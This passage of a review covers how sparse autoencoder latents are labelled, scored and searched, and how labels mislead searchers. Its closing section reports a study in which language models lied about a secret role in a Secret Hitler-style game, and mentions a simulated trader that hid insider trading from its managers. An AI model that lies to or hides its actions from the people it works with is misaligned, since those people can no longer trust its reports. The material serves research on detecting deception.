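A unit can also seem to mean different things depending on the collection of text its top examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. The top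 sentences from a collection of novels were about characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

To find out how common this was, the team used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Some rankings used a neuron and others a random direction in activation space. The table gives the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

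| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. More worryingly, random directions also showed clear patterns, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron represented anything in particular.

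Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to different neighbours in each one. And people are quick to see patterns. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while another found only 0.56.

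Some directions did have a stable meaning. The team checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

SAE latents are probably less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, and its top ten are just the sentences with the highest values, whereas a latent is inactive on almost all text. But the text collection still determines which of a latent's uses a searcher sees, and even Neuronpedia doesn't use the same collection for every latent. Its page for the Llama latent used SlimPajama, while its page for a latent in a small Pythia model used passages from the Pile.

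### Silence on similar texts

Even when the examples have one clear meaning, the latent may be inactive on other texts with the same meaning. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 examples from 2 million tokens of text: the ten strongest, plus five drawn from the rest with a preference for higher activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it was active. GPT-4.1-mini never saw a label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

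The main test used a dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents that passed the team's filters, 1,347 had examples that were easy to interpret by a standard automated score. Most of these latents had high sensitivity, but 82 (6 percent) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

The low scores seem to reflect the latents themselves rather than poor imitations among the generated texts. Annotators compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, versus 83 percent of real examples of the same latent.

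Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65 thousand latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after the team adjusted for how often latents were active. It also appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which show less absorption. Dictionaries that allowed more latents to be active at once had higher sensitivity.

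These averages probably make latents look more reliable than they are. The study excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples and latents that stopped activating when the team shortened the examples. The results therefore largely leave out rare concepts and concepts that depend on long contexts.

The test also covers only texts that closely resemble a latent's own examples, while a searcher usually has a broader concept in mind. Turner and colleagues tested sensitivity to broader concepts on latents that Anthropic had presented as representing brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They had Claude rate how relevant each concept was to each of their 160,000 snippets, and found that the latents were inactive on most of the highly rated ones. For example, Claude rated a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue 10 out of 10 for relevance to brain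 science, but the brain science latent was inactive throughout it.

Other latents covered more of the snippets but were often harder to connect to the concept. The one that responded to the most brain science snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in human studies. The most responsive latent for transit infrastructure had no clear meaning. Tourist attractions were an exception, because a latent for the history of attractions was active on every snippet rated 9 or 10.

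The examples of the brain science latent could mislead a searcher into thinking that it covers neuroscience in general. But the latent isn't active on the passage about nerve fibres, so someone who started from that passage might wrongly conclude that the dictionary had no latent for brain science.

### Looking beyond the strongest examples

The simplest precaution is to sample randomly from all the passages on which a latent is active. In the invented case of delayed flights, a random sample of 20 of the 1,000 passages would include an average of six that are not apologies, and the chance of it including none is below one in a thousand.

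When Paulo and colleagues showed a language model only the top passages for one latent, it described the latent as representing buffers, things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. Another model then used each description to tell passages that activated the latent from passages that did not. It was 74 percent accurate with the narrow description and 93 percent accurate with the broader one.

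Sampling widely can also hide a pattern. The top passages for another latent were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them was 89 percent accurate. The wider sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which was 54 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. So it makes sense to read both the strongest passages and a random sample, and to keep the two lists separate.

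Another approach is to sort the examples by topic before reading them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent by activation, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. Earlier work had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but the method showed that it responds to quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an". In the invented case, the top 1 percent would include all 1,000 active passages, and the non-apologies would probably form a cluster of their own.

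The method was less informative for SAE latents. The five descriptions of a Gemma Scope latent tended to agree, but this is weak evidence that the latent has only one meaning, because the descriptions predicted so little. Even the best of the five hardly separated texts that fit the description from other texts, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.85.

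Using several collections, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, helps with rare concepts and with patterns that are peculiar to one source. A searcher can also write new texts to test a specific idea about a latent. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, automated this with GPT-5, which proposes four explanations from the top ten examples, writes texts to test each one, and revises them according to the activations. Neuronpedia's description of one unit was "English negative contractions" ending in "n't". The tests found no activity on "won't" or "don't", and the unit turned out to respond specifically to "can't". (It belonged to a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE.)

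Such tests work well for narrowing an explanation that is too broad, but they are less suited to discovering a second meaning because the explanations still come from the top ten examples. Checking an explanation on random text does not help much either. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. A small random sample will probably include neither, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates will seem perfectly accurate.

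Sampling across activation levels has a similar limit. If non-apologies made up 2 percent of the active passages instead of 30, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about two times in three. A searcher with a particular concept in mind can avoid this by writing twenty non-apologies and checking whether the latent is active on them. But Turner and colleagues warn that generated texts also have blind spots, which are hard to predict. Twenty non-apologies of one line each, for instance, would not activate a latent that is active only when the text includes the earlier paragraph about the data leak.

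## How automated labels are written and how they go wrong

Most people who search a dictionary read labels before they read any max-activating examples. Language models usually write these labels from the same kind of examples, so the labels miss what the examples don't show, and the models may add mistakes.

### From examples to a label

The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, available as a software library called Delphi, collects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which a latent is active, marks the active tokens, and lists the strength of each activation. A language model then describes what the marked text has in common. It is instructed to be brief and not to list several possible interpretations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) similarly uses a labelling prompt that limits the model to one or two sentences about the pattern that all the examples share.

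Short labels are easier to search, but asking for them only suits latents with a single meaning. If half of a latent's passages are about delayed flights and the other half are non-apologies, the labeling model has to leave one group out or use a phrase vague enough to cover both, such as "customer communication". A search for non-apologies would probably fail in either case.

### Scoring the label

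A second language model then tests the label. In detection scoring, it reads the label and a shuffled set of passages, and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. Half the passages activate the latent, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

Suppose a latent is active only on apologies with an "if" in them, and its label is simply "apologies".

| Passage | Is the latent active? | Answer based on the label |
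|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry if anyone felt offended." | Yes | Yes |
| "I apologise if my words upset you." | Yes | Yes |
| "Sorry if this was unclear." | Yes | Yes |
| "The train to Leeds leaves at nine." | No | No |
| "Fold in the flour slowly." | No | No |
| "Shares fell by two percent." | No | No |

The label scores 100 percent although it is too broad. If the three inactive passages were sincere apologies, such as "I'm sorry I broke your window", the second model would get all three wrong and the score would drop to 50 percent.

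Inactive passages are usually sampled at random, so few of them closely resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. In their tests, with 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent, the median label scored 74 percent and random labels scored 51 percent.

A simpler check, in which people look at the strongest examples and judge whether the label fits, favours broad labels even more. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it scores as well on this check as the correct label, "pet". The reverse check, whether the neuron is active on every picture that fits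 the label, penalises "animal" but gives "dog" a perfect score. The team tested 18 measures of label quality, and only five reliably gave lower scores both to labels that were too broad and to those that were too narrow.

One remedy is to choose harder inactive passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes scoring a label by how well it distinguishes its latent from similar ones.

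Another common test, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in each passage, and the second model judges whether they fit the label. Fuzzing and detection can give very different scores for the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that is active on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90 percent on fuzzing but 43 percent on detection. The label identified the right word but was too vague about where the word had to occur.

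A scorer may not need the label to do well on fuzzing tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached 97.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models given the labels.

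Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia hadn't stored them, and the rule's advantage shrank under a different assumption about where they were. The language models also didn't seem to use the rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a fuzzing score of 90 percent is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

Label scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the choice of text collection and the examples drawn from it affected scores more than the SAE's design did. If a search tool hides latents with low-scoring labels, an unlucky draw of examples could hide the one the searcher wants.

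### What each error does to a search

Different mistakes in a label cause different problems for a searcher. The table shows labels that a non-apology latent might receive.

| Error | Possible label | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Polite business language" | The latent is one of hundreds with similar labels |
| Too narrow | "Apologies for data leaks" | The searcher finds the latent but rejects it as too specific |
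| Plainly wrong | "Conditional clauses in legal contracts" | Searches about apologies don't return the latent |
| One meaning of several | "Delayed flights" | Only people interested in flights find it |
| Silent about the output | "Customer complaints" | Someone looking for the source of the model's evasive replies passes over it |

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary with labels they had written by hand, and judged that 19 (38 percent) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven overlooked the latent's effect on the model's output, and two were factually wrong. The other three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words for what the researchers summarised as "temporal information in formal event announcements". The sample was small and came from one dictionary, and their standard was stricter than a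 searcher needs, since a long-winded label can still contain the right keyword.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia described a latent for Gemma 2 9B as representing coding syntax related to "web development or programming instructions". A language model wrote a text about a button on a web page to match this label, but the latent did not activate on it. The latent responds to the programming language Dart. A text about Dart's libraries produced an activation of 135.5, above the 80.6 that Neuronpedia listed as the latent's maximum. Because of the label, a search for "Dart" would miss this latent and a search for "web development" would wrongly return it.

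Sometimes a broad label suggests a different subject. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years of experience under one's belt, whose label was "belt". Someone looking for latents about experience would have no reason to open it.

A vague label can be less useful than no label at all. In early trials of their sensitivity test, Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write texts similar to a latent's examples. The resulting texts were less likely to activate the latent when the prompt also included its label. The team thinks this happened because some labels were too general and imprecise.

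Labels that are too narrow are harder to notice than false ones because they correctly describe some of the text that activates the latent. Delphi labelled one latent "The phrase 'so far'". A human expert found that the latent was also active on "thus far" and "to date". A keyword search for "to date" would find the latent under the expert's label but not under Delphi's.

In the second example from He and colleagues, GPT-5 had labelled a Llama 3.1 8B latent as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". The latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The mistake is understandable because "Hates" is such a verb, but the latent was inactive on a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends". Delphi also mislabelled a latent for tokens ending in "u", describing it as detecting short substrings. An error like this can leave a latent out of relevant search results and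 include it in irrelevant ones.

Both cases come from He and colleagues, who chose them to show the strengths of their own method. They trained a model to write labels directly from a latent's direction, and rewarded it when another model could use a label to write texts that strongly activated the latent. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts based on the new labels activated the latent 46 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 39 percent for labels by GPT-5. But the reward depends only on the strongest activation among several texts, which probably favours labels that list many specific triggers. The new Dart label, for example, names a library, a file and a class. Such a list gives a keyword search more to match, but it may still leave out some of the latent's uses.

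Storing several labels per latent, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* does, can cover meanings that a single label misses, but it also creates more accidental matches. When the researchers gave neurons other neurons' labels, the best of each neuron's five labels still scored 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.85 for the correct labels.

### How many labels are exact

Some labels describe their latents almost perfectly. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used labelled latents to detect AI-written text. As an informal check, they asked language models to turn some of the labels into regular expressions, which are patterns a program can match exactly, and compared the matches with the latents' real activations. The F1 score was at least 99.5 percent for about half of these latents. The other labels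 were too broad to varying degrees.

Dugan and colleagues explain how a label that is too broad can get a perfect score in the usual tests. Suppose a latent is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the text collection happens to follow "Hello", a language model will probably write the label "Tom", and no passage in the collection can show that the label is too broad.

The result is encouraging for latents that represent particular words or punctuation marks. It is less informative about abstract concepts such as non-apologies, because no simple text pattern matches every instance of them. The dictionaries were also partly specialised for detecting AI text, and many of their most useful latents responded to only one or two tokens.

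FADE tests labels for a wider range of latents. Puri and colleagues use four measures, all of which have a maximum of 1:

- Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the latent more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that fit the label activate the latent more strongly than those that don't.
- Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations are all on texts that fit the label.
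- Faithfulness measures how much changing the latent's activation can increase the share of the model's outputs that contain the concept.

Clarity is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. If the label is useless, p is about 0.5 and clarity is near zero.

The team applied these measures to 1,000 latents from a layer of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of two sizes. They tested Neuronpedia's labels and labels they generated with improved prompts.

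| Labels | Latents in the dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16 thousand | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65 thousand | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16 thousand | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65 thousand | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Every measure was lower in the larger dictionary, and clarity fell most. For Neuronpedia's labels, clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29, which corresponds to p falling from about 72 to 65 percent. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes each one harder for a language model to describe. The decline is unfortunate because people depend most on labels when a dictionary is too large to read.

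Paulo and colleagues found instead that labels scored higher in larger dictionaries. The difference may come from how the labels were tested. Their test used random inactive passages, so a slightly too broad label could still score well, but a language model writing new texts from that label would often miss what actually activates the latent. Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries, which may also explain some of the drop in clarity, because low sensitivity reduces clarity even when the label is right.

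A low clarity score may also make a label seem worse for search than it is. Puri and colleagues found a group of latents with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, so their labels were close to the concept but imprecise. Someone who searches for a related phrase might still find such a latent, and could then correct its label by reading the examples.

Better labelling helps only up to a point. Labels written by GPT-4o had a clarity of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for those by Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. Increasing the number of examples of the latent's activity from 5 to 50 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60.

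### Whether the label or the latent is at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to fix Delphi's errors with an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments. The agent could write test passages, look at weaker activations, amplify a latent and revise its label. They compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability experts, who wrote labels after testing their own prompts and amplifying latents on Neuronpedia. The table gives the average scores for 27 latents.

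| Labels written by | Detection | Average of detection, fuzzing and a text-similarity test |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The researchers' summary lists 58 percent for the experts, 82 percent for the agent and 84 percent for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are overall averages. The experts scored lowest on both measures.

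Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that latent quality limits the scores. Splitting, absorption and multiple meanings may leave many latents without an accurate one-sentence description. In support of this, the best label averaged 91.6 percent for latents that got at least half of their total activation from a single token, but only 76.7 percent for those whose most common token accounted for less than a tenth. Each group had only five latents.

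The test itself is another possible explanation. The expert's label for the "so far" latent, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's simpler label scored 97.5 percent. A careful description with several conditions seems harder for the second model to apply. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept whichever label scored highest also did better than both Delphi and the agent. High scores may therefore partly reflect how well a label suits the test. The expert's label would often serve a searcher better because it includes more of the phrases someone might look for.

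### Labels that leave out the output

Some latents, called output latents, are easier to describe by what they make the model say than by the texts that activate them. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the latents they examined were of this kind. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and the label based on them had a detection score of only 60 percent.

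A latent that promotes the word "reputation" may be active whenever that word is likely to come next, for example after "The scandal badly damaged the company's" or "Over the years she earned a". These passages look unrelated, so a language model that labels the latent from them alone might write a label about business news or past-tense verbs. Someone who searches for "reputation" would then miss the latent.

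Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the usual labels with two kinds based on a latent's output. The first kind uses the latent's direction, v. The model already has a matrix, W_U, that converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to the latent gives

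w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The highest scores in w belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses. This requires a single matrix multiplication and no text collection. For the second kind of label, the team amplified the latent while the model processed 32 random prompts, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turned the list of tokens into a label.

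They tested every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five texts that should activate the latent according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they had the model generate one set of texts with the latent amplified and one set with each of two random latents amplified. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the label, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

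The sample included 4,160 latents from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For dictionaries trained on the activations between layers, only about 57 percent of the usual labels passed the input test, which counted any difference in the right direction as a pass. On the output test, 49 percent of the usual labels passed, compared with 57 percent of labels based on the latent's direction and 55 percent of those based on amplification. These output-based labels did worse on the input test. Combining the two sources of information improved results on both tests by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method.

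Combining a label based on the texts that activate a latent with one based on its effect on the model's output can also reveal a meaning that neither label gives alone. One latent was active on texts about business and competition, and it made the model produce text about war. Together, these suggest that it represents war in a social or commercial sense, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A search for "trade war" could easily miss it under a label such as "competitive business language".

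Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the input-based and output-based labels | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| The output-based label is more general | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

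In the last two groups, which make up 36 percent of the sample, searching only the input-based labels would miss part of what each latent does. For example, one latent had an input-based label about political events and milestones, but its output-based label was about days, weeks and months.

Output-based labels that use a latent's direction did worse in a model's early layers, where a latent's effect on the output is less direct. They also depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may not work for a latent that represents something hard to express in words, such as a position in a text.

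The main advantage of output-based labels for a searcher may be that they don't need activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that appeared to be dead on Neuronpedia and used the output-based labels and token lists to construct 1,600 prompts for each. Among latents from dictionaries trained on the activations between layers, 62 percent activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9 percent for dictionaries trained on the output of the MLP, a component within each layer.

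In 73 percent of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. Success on such an unusual input shows that the latent can be active, but gives little evidence that it represents the concept in its label. A searcher can still use the label to find the latent and test it.

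## Searching labels by keyword or by meaning

Keyword search finds labels containing the same characters as the searcher's words, while semantic search finds labels with a similar meaning.

### Same characters or similar meaning

A keyword search returns every label that contains the typed string, so small differences in spelling matter. The string "apology" doesn't occur in the label "Apologies for data leaks", so a searcher has to type "apolog" to find both forms. But the results are predictable. A search for "Dart" returns every label that mentions the programming language, however long the label is.

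Semantic search uses an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The tool computes a list for every label in advance, computes another for the query, and sorts the labels by how closely their lists match the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity. A search for "insincere apology" can rank the label "evasive expressions of regret" high even though the two phrases share no words.

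A semantic search ranks labels by how close they are to the query, so unless the tool applies a cut-off, it returns a full page of results even if the dictionary has nothing relevant. The searcher has to decide whether any of them is close enough, and similar wording can be misleading. In a search for "insincere apology", the label "Sincere apologies" means nearly the opposite but may well outrank "Evasive expressions of regret".

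The table shows how a latent for non-apologies might fare under five different labels.

| Label of the latent | Keyword search for "apology" | Semantic search for "insincere apology" |
|---|---|---|
| "Evasive expressions of regret" | Misses it | Probably ranks it near the top |
| "Apologies for data leaks" | Misses it, though "apolog" would find it | Probably ranks it high |
| "Polite business language" | Misses it | Ranks it below every label that mentions apologies |
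| "Customer complaints" | Misses it | Ranks it somewhere in the hundreds |
| "Conditional clauses in legal contracts" | Misses it | Ranks it far down |

Semantic search can still find a latent when its label uses different words from the query or is somewhat too narrow. If the label is too broad, the latent ranks lower, often too low to make the shortlist. Neither keyword search nor semantic search can find a latent whose label is about the wrong subject.

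Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used semantic search over labels to find documents with a given property, such as a certain tone. Their dictionary, from the interpretability company Goodfire, had 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B. For each query, their program picked the latents with the closest labels and sorted the documents by how active those latents were on them. A language model could first rerank the latents by relevance, and results were slightly worse without this step. When the team rewrote all the labels using two text collections, results improved for documents that resembled those collections. These results are indirect evidence of how well label search finds latents, because the team scored the documents and not the choice of latents.

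Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, so no label search can return the other 4,015 (6 percent). They suggest that these labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many features it considered harmful. If so, someone looking for harmful behaviour would be especially likely to miss relevant latents.

The same work shows how far a label can be from the property that a latent tracks. The team had a model answer the same questions in different tones and looked for latents that were active on more of the answers in a given tone. One of the top latents for a casual tone was labelled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which a search for "casual" would find. For an imaginative tone, the label of one top latent described groups gathering to share stories in atmospheric or mysterious settings, and GPT-5 rated it as unrelated to the tone. On a scale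 from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same), the labels of the top five latents averaged 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for film genres, so most were at least close. The storytelling label may also be correct, since imaginative answers probably contain more stories. But a search for "imaginative" would probably miss this latent, even though it separated the two groups of answers well.

### The vocabulary problem

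Long before SAEs, researchers who study how people search libraries and computer systems knew that people choose different words for the same thing, which they call the vocabulary problem. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people to name objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.2. If the labeller and the searcher each use only their favourite word, a keyword search will fail more than four times in five.

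People choose many different terms even for simple subjects. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, describes a 1954 experiment in which 340 library students suggested subject headings for six books. The easiest was *The Complete Dog Book*, for which the correct heading was "Dogs". The students produced an average of 62 different headings per book, and the most common heading for a book made up only 29 percent of the suggestions on average. In a later study, even when two experienced searchers worked on identical questions, they chose exactly the same terms in only 1.5 percent of 800 comparisons.

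Bates attributes part of the mismatch to the fact that an indexer describes a document they have at hand, while a searcher has to describe something they haven't seen yet. Labels for latents have the same problem. The language model that writes a label is given a set of passages and might correctly describe them as "'if' after 'sorry'". Someone looking for non-apologies starts from an idea and is unlikely to type that.

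Semantic search solves the easier part of the vocabulary problem, where two people use synonyms such as "forest" and "woods". It helps less when they describe different aspects of the same thing. For example, "deflecting blame", "corporate damage control" and "conditional politeness" all fairly describe a latent for non-apologies, but each is closer in meaning to many other labels than to the other two.

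One remedy is to store several labels for each latent. Furnas and colleagues found that long lists of alternative names for each object could raise success rates three- to fivefold. A searcher can get some of the same benefit by trying several queries. If five wordings each had an independent 20 percent chance of matching the label, at least one would match 67 percent of the time.

Different wordings of a query can return entirely different results. Bates ran four versions of a query about free speech online on AltaVista, an early web search engine, including "freedom of speech" with "Internet" and "First Amendment" with "Web". The top ten results of the four searches had no page in common. Results for latents should overlap more, because a dictionary is much smaller than the web and semantic search depends less on exact wording. Still, one failed query is weak evidence that no label matches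 the concept, and even weaker evidence that the dictionary has no latent for it.

### One label for many latents

The opposite problem is that many latents can have identical labels, which McCann calls descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. The label may be accurate for each latent, but a search that returns it gives the searcher no way to tell which one they want.

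McCann measured this on 722 latents from SAEs for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these latents by hand in an earlier project, using only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

Information theory gives a way to express how much a label narrows the search. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Identifying one latent among N takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 latents. If n latents share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to pick out the right one. Averaging over all latents, the information in a label is

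I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) · log₂ nₐ

where nₐ is the number of latents with label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. The result is 6.65 bits, or 70 percent of what is needed. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing blindly among about seven latents.

These figures exaggerate the problem for someone searching a single dictionary. The 722 latents come from two models, many layers and several components within each layer, and each combination has its own dictionary. The "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 of these dictionaries, with an average of between five and six in each. More than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers, and a searcher who has already chosen a layer doesn't see the duplicates in other layers.

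But collisions also occur within a single site. Ten latents labeled "she" come from the same site, as do nine labeled "he". This is harmless if any "she" latent will do, but a searcher may need a particular one, perhaps because it is the one that affects a certain answer. A semantic search gives all ten the same score, so their order in the results is arbitrary. Opening three gives a 30 percent chance of finding the right one, and a 90 percent chance requires opening nine.

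It is hard to say how common this is in whole dictionaries. The researchers who labelled the latents were studying a few behaviours, and the most common labels are nearly all about grammatical number and gender, so collisions are more likely than in a random sample. McCann gives a similar reason for the higher collision rate in Gemma. The data also contain a discrepancy. The paper lists 470 latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, a total of 747, but mentions only one duplicate.

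McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat each other even more often, but hasn't tested this. Exact repeats may be rarer, because the human labels averaged three words and automated labels are often longer. But near-repeats such as "expressions of apology" and "text containing apologies" would be just as unhelpful to a searcher, and a count of identical labels would miss them.

More detailed labels would resolve some collisions. The researchers' notes on 70 of the latents distinguish "plural nouns" latents that are active in algebra from others that work in several languages or predict the words "are" and "were". A search tool that covered only the short labels would miss these differences. No label could help a searcher choose between two latents in cases of "incoherent splitting", which *DECODE* (2026) discusses. In these cases, the two latents divide a concept arbitrarily,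 for example by responding to different mathematical terms with no discernible pattern.

### Deception labels and a lying model

A label search can also return the kind of labels the searcher hoped for, but on latents that turn out not to matter. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Secret Agenda* when they looked for latents behind a model's lies.

The researchers adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players have secret roles. The model reads the transcript of five invented rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. Before the vote, the other players demand to know which side the model is on. Lying is against the rules, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt includes the instruction "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

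For Gemma 2, the team searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16 thousand latents, using keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They then checked whether the latents they found were active while the model lied. Four of them were inactive in most of the examples:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
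- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The same four latents were also mostly inactive on selected texts from an earlier study, in which a simulated stock trader hid its insider trading from its managers.

The team then tried to stop the lies by steering. They used Goodfire's dashboard for Llama 3.3 70B, which lets a user set a latent anywhere between full suppression (−1) and full amplification (+1). They hand-picked more than 100 latents with labels related to deception, scheming, identity and hiding secrets. To avoid political content, they used a version of the game about snails and slugs. The model still claimed "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the slugs. It lied whether they suppressed or amplified the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods".

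As a control, the team suppressed a latent labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas. So the dashboard could change the model's behaviour, at least for a concrete topic.

The team describes three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie, but the model's answers became much less coherent. Amplifying the latent labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in situations where it otherwise would not. Amplifying the one labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies. Someone searching the labels for deception or apologies would not expect to find that latent under a label about grammar.

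The team got a more encouraging result without choosing latents by label. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and sorted its answers by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. They used two Goodfire dictionaries, a labeled one for an 8B model and an unlabeled one for the 70B model, and ranked the latents in each by the difference in average activation between the answers with a trade and the refusals. In plots of the latents' activations, trades and refusals formed visibly separate groups for both dictionaries.

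### Why the deception latents did so little

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that searches based on automated labels fail to detect or control deception. At least four other explanations also fit their results, and these have different implications for someone searching for features.

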